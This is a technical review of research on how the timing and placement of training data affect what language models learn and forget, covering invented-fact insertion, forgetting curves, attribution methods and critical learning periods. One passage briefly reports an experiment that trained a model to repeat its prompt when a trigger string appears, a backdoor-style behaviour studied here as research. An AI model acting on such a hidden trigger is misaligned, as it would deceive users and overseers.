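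## Inserting invented facts at chosen steps

Most information in a training corpus appears in many documents, so it is hard to tell how much one exposure contributed to a model's knowledge of it. Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting text about people and events that do not exist. An invented fact appears nowhere else in the corpus, so the experimenter knows exactly when and how often the model trained on it. Estimates of memorisation from unaltered runs depend on the variation already in the data.

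In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to write 120 encyclopedia-style passages about invented subjects, such as the Zorgon-Calidus government of Mars. They resumed training from checkpoints of OLMo and inserted the passages into chosen batches.

### Passages and probes

The checkpoints came from early, middle and late in pretraining, after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. The researchers restored the optimizer state and the learning-rate schedule, and kept the original batches except where a passage replaced part of a sequence. Each batch had 2,048 sequences, so all 120 passages together altered only 6 per cent of them.

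Every run included three conditions, with 40 passages in each:

- **Repeated:** the model trained on the same passage ten times, once every 100 steps.
- **Paraphrased:** the schedule was the same, but the wording was different each time.
- **Once:** the model trained on the passage only at the start.

After 1,000 steps the researchers stopped inserting passages and trained for another 1,500 steps on text that none of the checkpoints had reached.

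They tested each passage with 15 sentences whose last few words were missing, and measured the log probability the model gave the missing words. Five sentences came straight from the passage and tested memorisation. Five reworded those sentences but kept the same endings. The last five required the model to combine several statements, for instance to name the moon that the Martian government had reached an agreement with.

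The researchers compared each probability with its value before the first exposure, not with a control branch. For an invented fact this is nearly as good, but a model can also get better at predicting a passage because it has learned the style of the other passages. This happened in *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), a suite of language models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, trained with and without inserted texts. Models trained on invented biographies also gave a higher probability to biographies from the same template that were not in their training data.

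Wei and colleagues could detect this because they randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts with no copies show how much of the improvement comes from familiarity with the format. They also revealed a mistake in one dataset of questions about incomplete sentences. The models answered more than half of the zero-copy questions correctly, while models trained without inserted text scored close to zero. Many questions shared their first sentence with questions in other groups, so the zero-copy questions were not really new.

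### How a fact rises and fades

Because AdamW spreads each gradient over many updates, the log probability keeps rising for several steps after the model trains on a passage. Chang and colleagues defined the immediate gain as the rise from just before the model trains on the passage to the highest value within the next 50 steps. After 50 steps, only about 0.5 per cent of the gradient's weight is left in the optimizer's running average.

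The log probability rose most with the first exposure and by a roughly constant amount with each later one. It fell between exposures, but not all the way back, so the gains accumulated.

To measure forgetting, the researchers calculated what share of the total gain remained $t$ steps after the last peak:

$$R(t) = \frac{\log p_{\text{peak}+t} - \log p_{\text{before}}}{\log p_{\text{peak}} - \log p_{\text{before}}}$$

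Here $p$ is the probability of the missing words, and "before" means before the first exposure. Plotted against the logarithm of time, this share fell along a nearly straight line:

$$R(t_2) \approx R(t_1) - a \log_{10}\frac{t_2}{t_1}$$

The formula describes logarithmic decay, although the paper calls it a power law. Every tenfold increase in time removes the same share $a$ of the original gain. On the memorisation probes, $a$ was 0.25 for repeated passages at the middle checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model.

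Suppose ten exposures to one passage raised the log probability of a missing phrase by 2, taking its probability from 0.10 per cent to 0.74 per cent. The size of this gain is made up for illustration, but the shares below follow from the published fit.

| Steps after the last peak | Share of gain left | Gain in log probability | Probability of the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.0 | 0.74% |
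| 100 | 60% | 1.2 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 0.7 | 0.20% |
| 25,000 | 0% | 0 | 0.10% |

The last row is an extrapolation, since training continued for only about 1,600 steps after the last exposure. It is also very sensitive to the slope $a$. At the late checkpoint, where $a$ was 0.20, the same calculation gives 39 per cent of the gain remaining after 1,000 steps instead of 35 per cent, but complete loss after about 93,000 steps instead of 25,000.

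Chang and colleagues use these extrapolated dates to explain why language models know little about obscure subjects. They suggest that if the gap between a fact's appearances is longer than the time the model takes to forget it completely, the gains from each appearance never accumulate, however long training lasts. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the forgetting time is very uncertain.

Repeated passages produced larger gains than paraphrased ones, but those gains faded faster, and by step 2,000 the two conditions had reached similar levels. With paraphrased passages, the model did almost as well on reworded sentences as on exact ones. Gains were smallest on questions that required combining statements, and in most cases they faded most slowly there.

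### Model size, batch size and training stage

The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter model. Chang and colleagues compared the two models' middle checkpoints at the same starting learning rate, so a difference in learning rate does not explain the gap.

They also reduced the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128. The immediate gains grew, presumably because each passage made up a larger share of its batch, but the model forgot faster. For repeated passages at the middle checkpoint, the extrapolated time to complete loss fell from about 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. Much of this drop reflects the smaller batch using 16 times fewer tokens per step. Measured in steps, the time fell from about 25,000 to 11,000. The small-batch runs also started with a fresh optimizer state, so batch size was not the only difference.

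The immediate gain did not clearly change between the early and late checkpoints. The rate of forgetting did, but the learning rate had fallen too. When the researchers gave every checkpoint the same constant learning rate (and the smaller batch), the apparent improvement at the late checkpoint disappeared. These are the values of $a$ for memorisation in the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Condition | Early | Middle | Late |
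|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated, original learning rates | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Repeated, same learning rate | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Paraphrased, original learning rates | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrased, same learning rate | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, reached a different conclusion with nearly the same passages. They continued training OLMo checkpoints on medical abstracts, inserted the passages ten times, and tested the models at the end. Later checkpoints learned less about the invented subjects. They also forgot more, which the study measured as lost performance on six standard benchmarks. The main runs used the same learning rate for every checkpoint, and the pattern also held at other learning rates and batch sizes.

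Chang and colleagues measured the rise within 50 steps of each exposure, whereas Kim and colleagues measured how much was left at the end of training, as a proportion of the starting value. A model that learns just as quickly but forgets faster would look unchanged by the first measure and worse by the second. The memorisation results at a constant learning rate fit this explanation, though forgetting did not get faster on the questions that required combining statements. Kim and colleagues also used checkpoints from the very end of pretraining, well beyond the 1.5 trillion tokens at which Chang and colleagues stopped.

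Kim and colleagues explain the decline by how widely a model spreads its use of stored information. In each layer of a transformer, one set of weights determines how strongly the layer draws on each of many stored vectors. For every layer $l$, the researchers averaged the strength of each vector $i$ over a sample of text and converted the averages into shares $s_{l,i}$ that add up to 1. The knowledge entropy is

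$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_l \sum_i s_{l,i} \log s_{l,i}$$

If a layer draws equally on four vectors, it contributes 1.39 to knowledge entropy. If one vector has a 97 per cent share and the other three have 1 per cent each, the layer contributes 0.17. Knowledge entropy fell throughout pretraining, so the models relied increasingly on a few vectors. The researchers suggest that learning new facts then requires overwriting vectors already in heavy use.

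Across checkpoints, knowledge entropy correlated with learning at 0.94 and with forgetting at −0.96. These correlations are weak evidence of a cause, because anything that changes steadily during training would have similar ones. Two other kinds of entropy that Kim and colleagues measured also fell throughout training.

Their intervention is better evidence. They took the final checkpoint and scaled up the weights behind the least active half of the vectors. The model then learned more from the passages and forgot less. Scaling those weights to make the vectors even less active had the opposite effect. Even with the weights scaled up, the model did worse than an earlier checkpoint with about the same knowledge entropy, so something else must also have changed during pretraining.

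The stage at which a model learns best also depends on the measure. The earliest checkpoints improved the most relative to where they started, but checkpoints from about halfway through pretraining tended to reach the best final scores.

### When recall has to form first

Chang and colleagues' earliest checkpoint had already been trained on 170 billion tokens. When a model has only just started training, exposure to a fact may have little effect because the model has not yet developed a way to retrieve facts.

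Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small transformers from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had six attributes, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. They tested the models on each person with sentence patterns that had not appeared in that person's training biographies, so a model could not succeed by memorising the text.

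Learning went through three phases. The models first learned which birthplaces and employers were common overall. Their loss then plateaued at the lowest value possible using these frequencies alone. They began to link people to their attributes only after this plateau, which lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people.

To find out what happened during the plateau, the researchers saved checkpoints from one training run and trained new models from scratch, each using one checkpoint's attention patterns in place of its own. Attention patterns determine how much each token draws on every earlier one. The later in the plateau the checkpoint came from, the faster the new model learned, and with patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau at all. Patterns from the first thousand steps or so were worse than those of an untrained model.

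The biographies from the plateau had therefore built the means of retrieving facts, although accuracy alone would date the learning to the third phase.

The mix of people in the training data also affected learning. When some people appeared much more often than others, the plateau was shorter, but the model learned about the rare ones more slowly. Changing the mix during training, to combine the advantages of uneven and even mixes, gave the best results. This can also change how often each person appears in total, so Zucchet and colleagues showed that the data schedule affects how much a model learns, but not that the order alone does.

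### The same dose at different times

One experiment in *Hubble* varies when texts are inserted during training but keeps the amount of inserted text fixed. Wei and colleagues trained six models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They inserted all the texts, including book passages, biographies and test questions, within one half or one quarter of the run.

The model that trained on the texts only in the first quarter of the run had not memorised them by the end. Training on them only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them throughout the run. Total exposure to the texts was the same in each case, so the timing affected how much the model retained.

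Confining the texts to one quarter also puts the copies closer together. A text with 256 copies appears about every 190 steps when its copies are spread over the whole run, but about every 47 steps within a quarter. Spacing probably matters, since Wei and colleagues found that their 8-billion-parameter models memorised less when the same copies were spread over 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Some of the last quarter's advantage over even spacing may therefore come from closer packing. Closer packing cannot explain why the first quarter did so badly, because its copies were packed just as closely.

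The learning rate also fell during the run, which should have weakened the effect of each late exposure. The model still remembered the late texts best, so having less time to forget them mattered more than the lower learning rate.

These results do not show that the model learned less from the early texts. In all four quarter-length experiments, memorisation rose during training on the texts, peaked when the insertions ended, and then declined. Wei and colleagues evaluated checkpoints every 2,000 steps, so the first three quarters could be compared 12,000 steps after each one's insertions ended. But each placement has only one run, so a small difference could come from the seed.

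"Forgotten" here means that simple tests found no memory of the text. Wei and colleagues describe their tests as giving a lower limit on what the model remembers. If developers follow their advice to put sensitive data early in training, other methods might still recover it.

Heavy repetition may have a more lasting effect. In their run with ten experiments, Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted some benchmark questions and answers only between roughly 30 and 60 billion tokens into training, then trained the model on another 150 billion. The model forgot much of this material, but an effect was still detectable for questions repeated 144 times. An effect was also detectable for questions repeated four times, but not for those repeated at the rates in between. The researchers attribute the effect at four repeats to differences between the groups of questions, which could also have contributed to the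 effect at 144.

In a second test of timing on the same run, the researchers marked some of the training text by adding random noise to the model's inputs, then checked statistically whether they could detect the marks. Marks added later in training were easier to detect, which again suggests that the final model depends more on recent data.

Another experiment in that run varied the amount of inserted text to keep the model's knowledge near a target. Bordt and Pawelczyk took four of Chang and colleagues' passages, generated 10,000 paraphrases of each, and tested the model every 1,000 steps. If the average probability of the correct answers was below the target, the program inserted more paraphrases over the next 1,000 steps. If it was above the target, the program inserted fewer. The target rose steadily to 0.08, and the model finished at 0.05, answering a quarter of the factual questions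 correctly. The inserted text came to 26 million tokens, or 0.012 per cent of the data. Because the program adjusted the amount of text in response to the model's results, this experiment can estimate how much text a model needs to learn a fact, but not the effect of timing.

### From facts to behaviours

It is hard to estimate from these forgetting curves how long a habit acquired early in training would last, mainly because nothing else in the corpus supports an invented fact. Once the insertions stop, the model gets no further training on it. But a tendency to be polite, or to refuse certain requests, may be supported by millions of ordinary documents, and later text can maintain, strengthen or weaken it. Such a tendency could decay much more slowly than an invented fact, or not at all.

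Removal is also less informative when the supporting text is spread widely through the training data, as it was for many of the real facts in Nadkarni and colleagues' restarts. Removing one window of that text could have very little effect on a habit, even though the text as a whole is essential to it.

Bordt and Pawelczyk's run contains examples at both ends of this range. One experiment trained the model to repeat its prompt when a trigger string appeared. This behaviour is nearly as isolated as an invented fact, and even a model with 179 million parameters learned it. Another experiment inserted 500,000 synthetic mathematics problems, which made up 0.09 per cent of the data. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then solved 51.5 per cent of new five-step problems, compared with 5.8 per cent for a model trained without the inserted problems. The model trained without them still solved 39 per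 cent of one-step problems, far above the 4 per cent expected from guessing, so part of the skill came from the ordinary corpus. The 179-million-parameter model did poorly even on the easiest problems.

A model can also memorise inserted examples without gaining the general skill. In *Hubble*, models that had memorised the answers to test questions mostly did no better on other questions from the same test, and on one test of pronouns they did worse. When a model memorised examples of a behaviour is therefore weak evidence of when it acquired the behaviour.

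A closer test would insert an invented skill. For the arithmetic model, this could be a new operation with its own symbol that appears nowhere else in the data. Researchers could put the same number of examples in different windows and test the model on new problems at several horizons. They would know the exact dose and timing, as with an invented fact, but the model would have to generalise. An invented skill would still not represent a habit that the whole corpus supports.

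### Invented facts as a test for gradient methods

These experiments measured the effects of exposures directly but did not use those measurements to score gradient methods. Wei and colleagues mention attribution only as a tool that future work may need to separate memorisation from generalisation. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* scores a gradient method, TRAK, on invented facts, but only on whether it finds the right documents.

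Chang and colleagues' design would suit such a test well. For every exposure, a method could predict the change in log probability after 1, 50 and 1,000 steps. TracIn would probably fail at the longest horizon, and any formula based on SGD would miss the delayed peak. AdamW-influence could in principle predict both the peak and the fading, but gradient methods have not reliably predicted the effects of pretraining data as far as 1,000 steps ahead.

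The method should also have to beat a simple rule that applies the average forgetting curve to every passage. That rule would predict the general rise and fall quite well without using any gradients. A useful method would have to predict which passages the model retains longer than average, and whether training on a passage at another step would have made the model retain it longer.

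## What records of finished runs show about timing

Some developers publish a run's checkpoints and the order of its training data. Researchers can use these records to study timing without training anything new, but they never observe a run without the data they are studying. They have to use a substitute for that run, such as texts the model had not trained on, an estimate from gradients, or the finished model's loss on batches from other parts of the run.

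### Comparing trained and untrained texts

When training data is shuffled randomly, a text used at step 10,000 differs only by chance from one used at step 50,000 or never used. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) used this natural experiment to estimate how much training on a text at a given step improved the model's prediction of that text.

Their method, difference-in-differences, comes from econometrics. Suppose a model gives two groups of texts the following average log probabilities just before and just after it trains on one of the groups.

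| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts used for training in between | −105 | −98 | +7 |
| Held-out texts | −102 | −97 | +5 |

Judging by the "after" column alone, training on the texts seems to have done harm. But those texts were harder to begin with, and they improved by 7 while the held-out texts improved by 5. The estimated effect of training on them is therefore 2. In general,

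$$\hat\tau_{g,c} = \left[\bar Y_c(g) - \bar Y_{g-1}(g)\right] - \left[\bar Y_c(\infty) - \bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\right]$$

where $\bar Y_c(g)$ is the average log probability at checkpoint $c$ of texts used at step $g$, and $\infty$ marks the held-out texts.

The held-out texts stand in for the missing run, which requires two assumptions. The first, parallel trends, is that the trained texts would also have improved by 5 if the model had never trained on them. This would fail if the trained texts were mostly computer code and the model happened to be improving quickly at code. The second, no anticipation, is that training on a text has no effect before it happens.

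Lesci and colleagues applied the method to the Pythia models trained on data without duplicates, covering the first pass of 95,000 steps. Checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so they treated the batches between two checkpoints as one group and sampled 100 texts from each group, plus 2,000 held-out texts.

Training on a text had a larger effect at the next checkpoint if the text was used early in the run, and the size of the effect followed the learning-rate schedule. The effect then faded and levelled off after about 25,000 steps. Larger models retained more of it, and the smallest, with 70 million parameters, retained no detectable effect. By the end of the pass, the most recent texts had the largest effects, while the effects of many earlier groups were too small to distinguish from zero. With only 100 texts per group, a small lasting effect could easily be missed.

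The 2023 paper that introduced Pythia found that a text's position in the training order did not affect whether the model memorised it. The paper counted sequences the model could reproduce exactly, and this measure may be too coarse to detect small changes in the probability the model assigns to a text.

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for smaller effects using far more texts. They correlated the probability a finished model gives each training text with the step at which the model trained on it. If the order was random and left no trace, the expected correlation is zero, whatever the texts contain. The measured correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1, and later texts tended to be more probable. With a million texts, chance correlations have a standard deviation of only 0.001, so a correlation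 of 0.01 is ten standard deviations from zero.

Some texts are easier to predict than others, which adds noise. The researchers reduced it by comparing each text's probability with its probability under another model, ideally one trained on nearly the same data in a different order. After a further 544 billion tokens of training, they could still detect the order of the data in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model's first pass.

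The test also strongly suggests that pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model often used to study training, was trained on the data with duplicates, contrary to its documentation. If so, anyone relying on the documented order would misjudge when its texts appeared in training.

These comparisons only measure how training on a text affects the model's prediction of that text. They can't show whether the worked examples at step 2,000 helped the arithmetic model solve its test problems. Held-out texts work as a comparison for prediction because the model didn't train on them. The equivalent comparison for the test problems would need a second arithmetic model trained without the worked examples, and there isn't one.

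### Influence over a whole run

Data value embedding uses gradients to estimate the result of the counterfactual run that was not carried out. In the Pythia run described earlier, its scores started high, dropped and stayed low for a long stretch, then rose. Wang and colleagues attribute the high early scores to large early gradients, which soon shrink. When they measured influence at successive checkpoints, the earliest texts lost much of their influence but still had more than later texts.

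They then checked the pattern with new training runs. At chosen stages, a program selected texts whose gradients pointed in a similar direction to those of a validation batch, and at other stages it chose texts at random. Selecting by gradient only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked nearly as well as doing so throughout. Selecting this way only during the strong start, less than 4 per cent of the run, gave about half of the full improvement.

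This is useful evidence about when in training to use compute on data selection. It is weaker evidence that the middle data had little influence, because selection may have diminishing returns, in which case skipping it for any long stretch would do little harm. A sharper test would be to select data only between steps 2,000 and 20,000, which should help very little if the scores are right.

The measure of Nishida and colleagues doesn't estimate a missing run at all. It compares each update with the parameters $\theta_T$ that the run eventually reached:

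$$\text{contribution at step } t = \|\theta_T - \theta_t\|^2 - \|\theta_T - \theta_{t+1}\|^2$$

If training on a batch reduces the squared distance to the final parameters from 100 to 97, the batch contributes 3. The researchers used gradients at saved checkpoints to divide this amount among its examples. They call the measure task-agnostic because it doesn't depend on any test.

In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the average contribution was small at first, peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000, and then declined. Until about step 70,000, at most roughly 1 per cent of examples pushed the model away from its final parameters, but near the end 8 to 10 per cent did. Texts about literature were more prominent among the high contributors early on, and texts about science and computing later. These changes were broadly similar across six model sizes but tended to come earlier in larger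 models.

Under both methods, data from different stages contributes unequally, and contributions rise after a weak stretch. The results differ for the beginning and end of training, probably in part because Wang and colleagues divided out the learning rate and Nishida and colleagues didn't. Late contributions must also shrink under the distance measure, because little distance remains to cover. The two studies' runs also differ in length, so their step numbers can't be matched directly.

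The checkpoint approximation is also weakest early in training. Nishida and colleagues compared it with exact values for the 70-million-parameter model and found rank correlations of 0.59 early, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late. When they instead scored examples by their effect on the loss for particular subjects, using a method like TracIn, they did not consistently find the shift from literature to science. The shift may therefore reflect the path the parameters took more than what the model needed to learn.

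Distance between parameters can be a poor guide to behaviour. In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) trained pairs of GPT-2 models on data that differed only in one of the 256 rows in the batch at step 200. After training, the parameters of each pair were up to 44 per cent as far apart as those of models with different seeds. But the loss barrier between the paired models was at most 3 per cent of the barrier between models with different seeds, so each pair had stayed in the same low-loss region.

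### Scoring past batches with the finished model

A simpler method is to measure the finished model's loss on every batch it trained on and plot that loss against the step at which it trained on the batch. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) call this plot the training re-evaluation curve in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*. Batches from other parts of the run serve as the comparison, in place of a counterfactual run. If the data is shuffled, all batches are equally difficult on average, so a dip in the curve shows that the model retained data from that part of the run especially well.

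#### Predicting the curve

The curve can be predicted before training because of AdamW's weight decay. At each step, AdamW multiplies the parameters by $1 - \eta_t\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay, and then adds the new update. The final parameters are therefore a weighted sum of all past updates, in which update $i$ has weight

$$c_i = \eta_i\lambda \prod_{j=i+1}^{T} (1 - \eta_j\lambda)$$

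An early update has a lower weight because every later step shrinks it, and an update made at a low learning rate has a low weight from the start. (This is separate from AdamW's running averages of gradients, which had little effect on the shape of the curve.)

The weights alone predict too much retention of early data. Bergsma and colleagues suggest that an early update suited the model as it was then and is less suitable for the final one. They therefore predict the shape of the curve as

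$$1 - \sqrt{c}\;\hat t^{\,m}$$

where $c$ is now the weight divided by the largest weight, $\hat t$ is the fraction of training completed, and $m$ is a fitted exponent. Suppose a run has 100 steps, $\eta\lambda$ is 0.01 for the first 70 and 0.0001 after that, and $m$ is 1.

| Step | Weight of the update | Predicted loss, scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.99 |
| 35 | 0.0070 | 0.71 |
| 70 | 0.0100 | 0.30 |
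| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.90 |

The model should best retain what it trained on just before the learning rate dropped. It should retain the last batch poorly because the final updates are so small.

The researchers fitted a rule for $m$ on models with 111 million parameters. The predicted and measured curves had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 for models of up to 3.3 billion parameters. This tests only the shape of the curves, since the formula doesn't predict the size of the loss.

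#### Placement tests

Bergsma and colleagues expected scarce, high-quality data to help most where the curve is lowest. They trained 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens each, 5 billion of which came from a mixture with extra code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models and put the code mixture in a different tenth of the run each time.

On every schedule, the model did best on new code when the training code was placed in the tenth of the run where the measured curve was lowest. The most informative schedule dropped the learning rate suddenly after 70 per cent of training. The ordinary training loss fell fastest after the drop, but the best place for the code was before it. When the learning rate instead declined steadily to zero, the best place was the last tenth. On each schedule, only the best placement did better than spreading the code evenly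 through the run.

Each placement had only one run, but within each schedule the loss on new code followed the curve across the ten positions, and seed noise would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

A further test used a 3.9-billion-parameter model that had finished training on 900 billion tokens. The researchers trained it on another 18 billion, including 1.3 billion from a mixture with extra mathematics. Placing that mixture halfway through, where the curve was low, worked slightly better than placing it at the end for all three learning rates they tried.

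However, the curve was not a reliable way to choose between learning rates. The highest of the three rates produced the lowest curve but the worst loss on new mathematics, worse than before the extra training. The researchers suspect that a high learning rate causes the model to memorise the text instead of learning something more general.

Bergsma and colleagues also used predicted curves to explain published results. Meta reported that training on school mathematics problems at the very end of pretraining helped the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 but not the 405-billion-parameter one. The proposed explanation is that this phase lasted only about three steps in the larger model (40 million tokens in batches of 16 million), with the learning rate close to zero. This is plausible, but the larger model may also have had less to gain from those problems. Bergsma and colleagues did not retrain any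 of the published models to check.

### Why low final loss is not the same as influence

The finished arithmetic model would probably have a low loss on a worked example used at step 2,000 of its run. But it trained on many similar examples afterwards, and those might have produced an equally low loss even if it had never used that one.

Easy text causes a similar problem when the data isn't shuffled. If a developer puts simple question-and-answer pairs at the end of a run, the curve will dip there even if the model retains nothing specific from them. Bergsma and colleagues avoid this by measuring the curve on a uniform mixture of data. If the data order was designed, a researcher could subtract the losses of a reference model, much as Kuditipudi and colleagues did, or use difference-in-differences with held-out text of the same kind.

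Recency is harder to separate from influence, because a model may predict its most recent texts well without having learned anything general from them. Recency may also not fully describe when a model was trained on a text. In *Fresh in memory*, a paper from 2025, researchers fine-tuned a model on six datasets one after another, then for 30 more passes on all six mixed together. A simple classifier could still use the model's internal activations to tell invented subjects in the first dataset from those in the last about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance, even though the model had used all six datasets equally recently.

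Early data can also have a large effect that doesn't show up in the finished model's loss on that data. Bergsma and colleagues see their results as a challenge to the large early effect that Wang and colleagues reported, because the finished model retains little of its early batches. But the weighted sum treats the later updates as fixed, and changing an early batch would change those updates too. A text can therefore affect the rest of training even if the finished model retains little of it. Wang and colleagues estimated the effect on a validation loss, so both findings could be true.

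### Findings tested by intervention

Experiments with altered data support the finding that models retain recent text best. In the *Hubble* experiments described earlier, models retained texts much better when they were inserted in the last quarter of training than when the same texts were inserted in the first. Speck and Shepard tested a single exposure by putting a 194-token passage in the altered row at step 200, using eight seeds. Fifty steps later, the loss on a passage was about 0.04 lower in models that had trained on it than in models that had trained on a different one. At the end of the run, 9,335 steps after the exposure, Speck and Shepard could not detect a difference.

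That result is more informative for the passage about an invented person. The smallest difference the test could reliably detect there was 0.025, so it would probably have detected the effect if most of it had lasted. For the passage about a real person, the threshold was 0.079, larger than the original effect, so the test could have missed the effect even if all of it had lasted.

The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives independent evidence that the learning-rate schedule affects when data is most useful. Its developers raised the share of curated data in the last tenth of training under two schedules. This helped when the learning rate stayed high until the last tenth and then fell, but scores were slightly lower when the rate had been falling gradually along a cosine curve. Bergsma and colleagues' formula would give the late data more weight under the first schedule, because the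 learning rate is much higher when the last tenth begins. The developers suggest that the model needs time to adapt to new data, and that under the cosine schedule the learning rate is by then too low for it to do so.

| Finding from records or estimates | Test with altered training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Models remember recent text best | Same texts inserted in different quarters of training | Supported |
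| Early and late data have the most influence | Data selection limited to those stages | Consistent, but not a direct test of the middle |
| Contributions shift from literature to science | None reported by Nishida and colleagues | Untested |
| High-quality data helps most where the re-evaluation curve is low | Same data placed at different points | Supported within a schedule, but not for choosing between schedules |
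| Predicted curves explain published training recipes | None by Bergsma and colleagues | Untested |

Researchers could test the shift from literature to science by training two models on the same total amount of each, one with more literature early and more science late, and the other with the order reversed. If the shift reflects what a model needs at each stage, the first model should do better on tests of both subjects, including tests given well after the last change in the data.

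## Changing the order in which training data is seen

Reordering the training data changes when a model sees each text but not how many times, so it can test the effect of timing. However, a new order usually also changes the learning rate at which the model trains on each text and the kind of text it trains on last.

### Temporary damage to the data

Some experiments keep the data in the same order but degrade it for part of training. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. At the start of training, they shrank every image from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarged it again, which blurred it roughly as a cataract would. They then trained the network on sharp images for 160 epochs, the same number as a control network.

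If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the finished network was much worse, with up to three times the control's error. To find out when the network was most sensitive, the researchers blurred the images for 40 epochs at a time, starting at different points. The damage to final accuracy was greatest at around epoch 30, in the middle of the period when accuracy normally rises fastest. Blur that started much later did little or no harm. Because each of these blurs lasted equally long, the differences in final accuracy show the effect of timing.

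The network recovered fully, however, after training on upside-down images or consistently swapped labels. Replacing the images with random noise did less harm than blurring them, even though noise contains no information about the photographs. Achille and colleagues suggest that the network wrongly learns from blurred images that images have no fine detail. If so, the damage comes from what the network learned early on, not just from the delay in starting on good data.

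They concluded that no amount of further training could undo the damage.

### Restarting the learning rate

The learning rate in the main experiment started at 0.05 and fell by 3 per cent every epoch, so the longer the network trained on blurred images, the lower the learning rate was when it switched to sharp ones.

| Epochs of blur | Learning rate when sharp images begin | Total learning rate over the 160 sharp epochs, relative to the control |
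|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 100% |
| 40 | 0.015 | 30% |
| 100 | 0.0024 | 5% |
| 140 | 0.0007 | 1.4% |

Every network got the same number of sharp images, but after a long period of blurred images the learning rate had fallen, so the sharp ones could change the parameters far less. Achille and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment at a constant learning rate. The damage still appeared, though over a longer time scale, so it does not require a falling rate. But the constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting rate in the main experiment, so the control does not show that the damage would persist at a high rate.

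Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, tested this directly by reproducing the damage in ResNet-18, another image classifier, and then resetting the learning rate to its starting value of 0.1 when the sharp images began. This nearly closed the gap. Higher rates after the restart produced better finished networks. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs of blur widened the gap, because that rate is far below the original schedule's, which would still have been about 0.05 or 0.03.

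The early blur was still a cause of the poor result in the original run. A network trained on sharp images for as long, under the same falling learning rate, did better, so the low rate alone does not explain the poor result. Pawlak refutes the stronger claim that the early data fixed the outcome whatever happened afterwards. The blur left the network unable to recover at the low learning rates that followed, but it could mostly recover at higher ones.

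Restarting helped less when Pawlak blurred only some of the ten classes. The network confused those classes with the ones that had always been sharp, even when its overall accuracy remained high. Early data can therefore have a lasting effect that is not visible in overall accuracy.

### Learning a second language late

People usually learn a second language less well if they start after childhood. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in GPT-2 and RoBERTa, language models with about 130 million parameters each. Some models alternated between English and either German or Finnish throughout training. Others trained on German or Finnish for six epochs and then on English for six. Both groups made the same number of passes through 600 million tokens of each language.

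Models that learned English second were as good at it as models that alternated between the two languages, or slightly better. Extending training to 48 epochs per language made the two groups more alike but still produced no critical period. The models that switched to English forgot nearly all of their first language.

However, the models that switched also got a new optimizer and a restarted learning rate when English began, and a restart removed most of the damage from the blur. Constantinescu and colleagues acknowledge that the restart may have contributed to their result. Without it, the models would have had the opposite problem of learning English at the lowest rates of the run. Recency also favoured the late learners, which trained only on English in the second half. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can learn a second language late if its learning-rate schedule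 is restarted, but not that timing is unimportant within one continuous run.

The researchers artificially produced a critical period by penalising changes to the parameters that mattered most for the first language. The models then kept more of that language but learned English much less well.

### Changing the first half of training

Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained language models with 100 million, 500 million or 1 billion parameters in two phases. For the first half of training, each model saw either English or one of four other corpora (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). The second half was the same for both groups, with three English batches for every batch from the other corpus. They held the learning rate constant after a short warm-up and reset nothing between phases.

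At all three sizes, the models that began on another corpus finished with a higher loss on English. Harwani and Zheng call this primacy bias, meaning that early data makes it harder for a model to learn later data. But the models that began on English also trained on much more of it. For the largest models, each half lasted 43,000 steps, so those that began on English trained on it for 75,250 steps and the others for 32,250. The researchers say that each half was long enough for the models to largely converge, which would make the extra English less important, but they didn't test this.

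A third model, trained on the second half alone, would help settle the question because it would get exactly as much English as the code-first model. If the code-first model did worse than the third model, the early code did harm. If it did better, the early code was useful and the gap came from the missing English.

Harwani and Zheng's proposed remedy has a similar problem. They replaced the batches in 30 per cent of all training steps with batches from a fixed sample of English, which lowered the final loss on English. The change added no new text, but it raised the share of steps spent on English from 37.5 to about 56 per cent.

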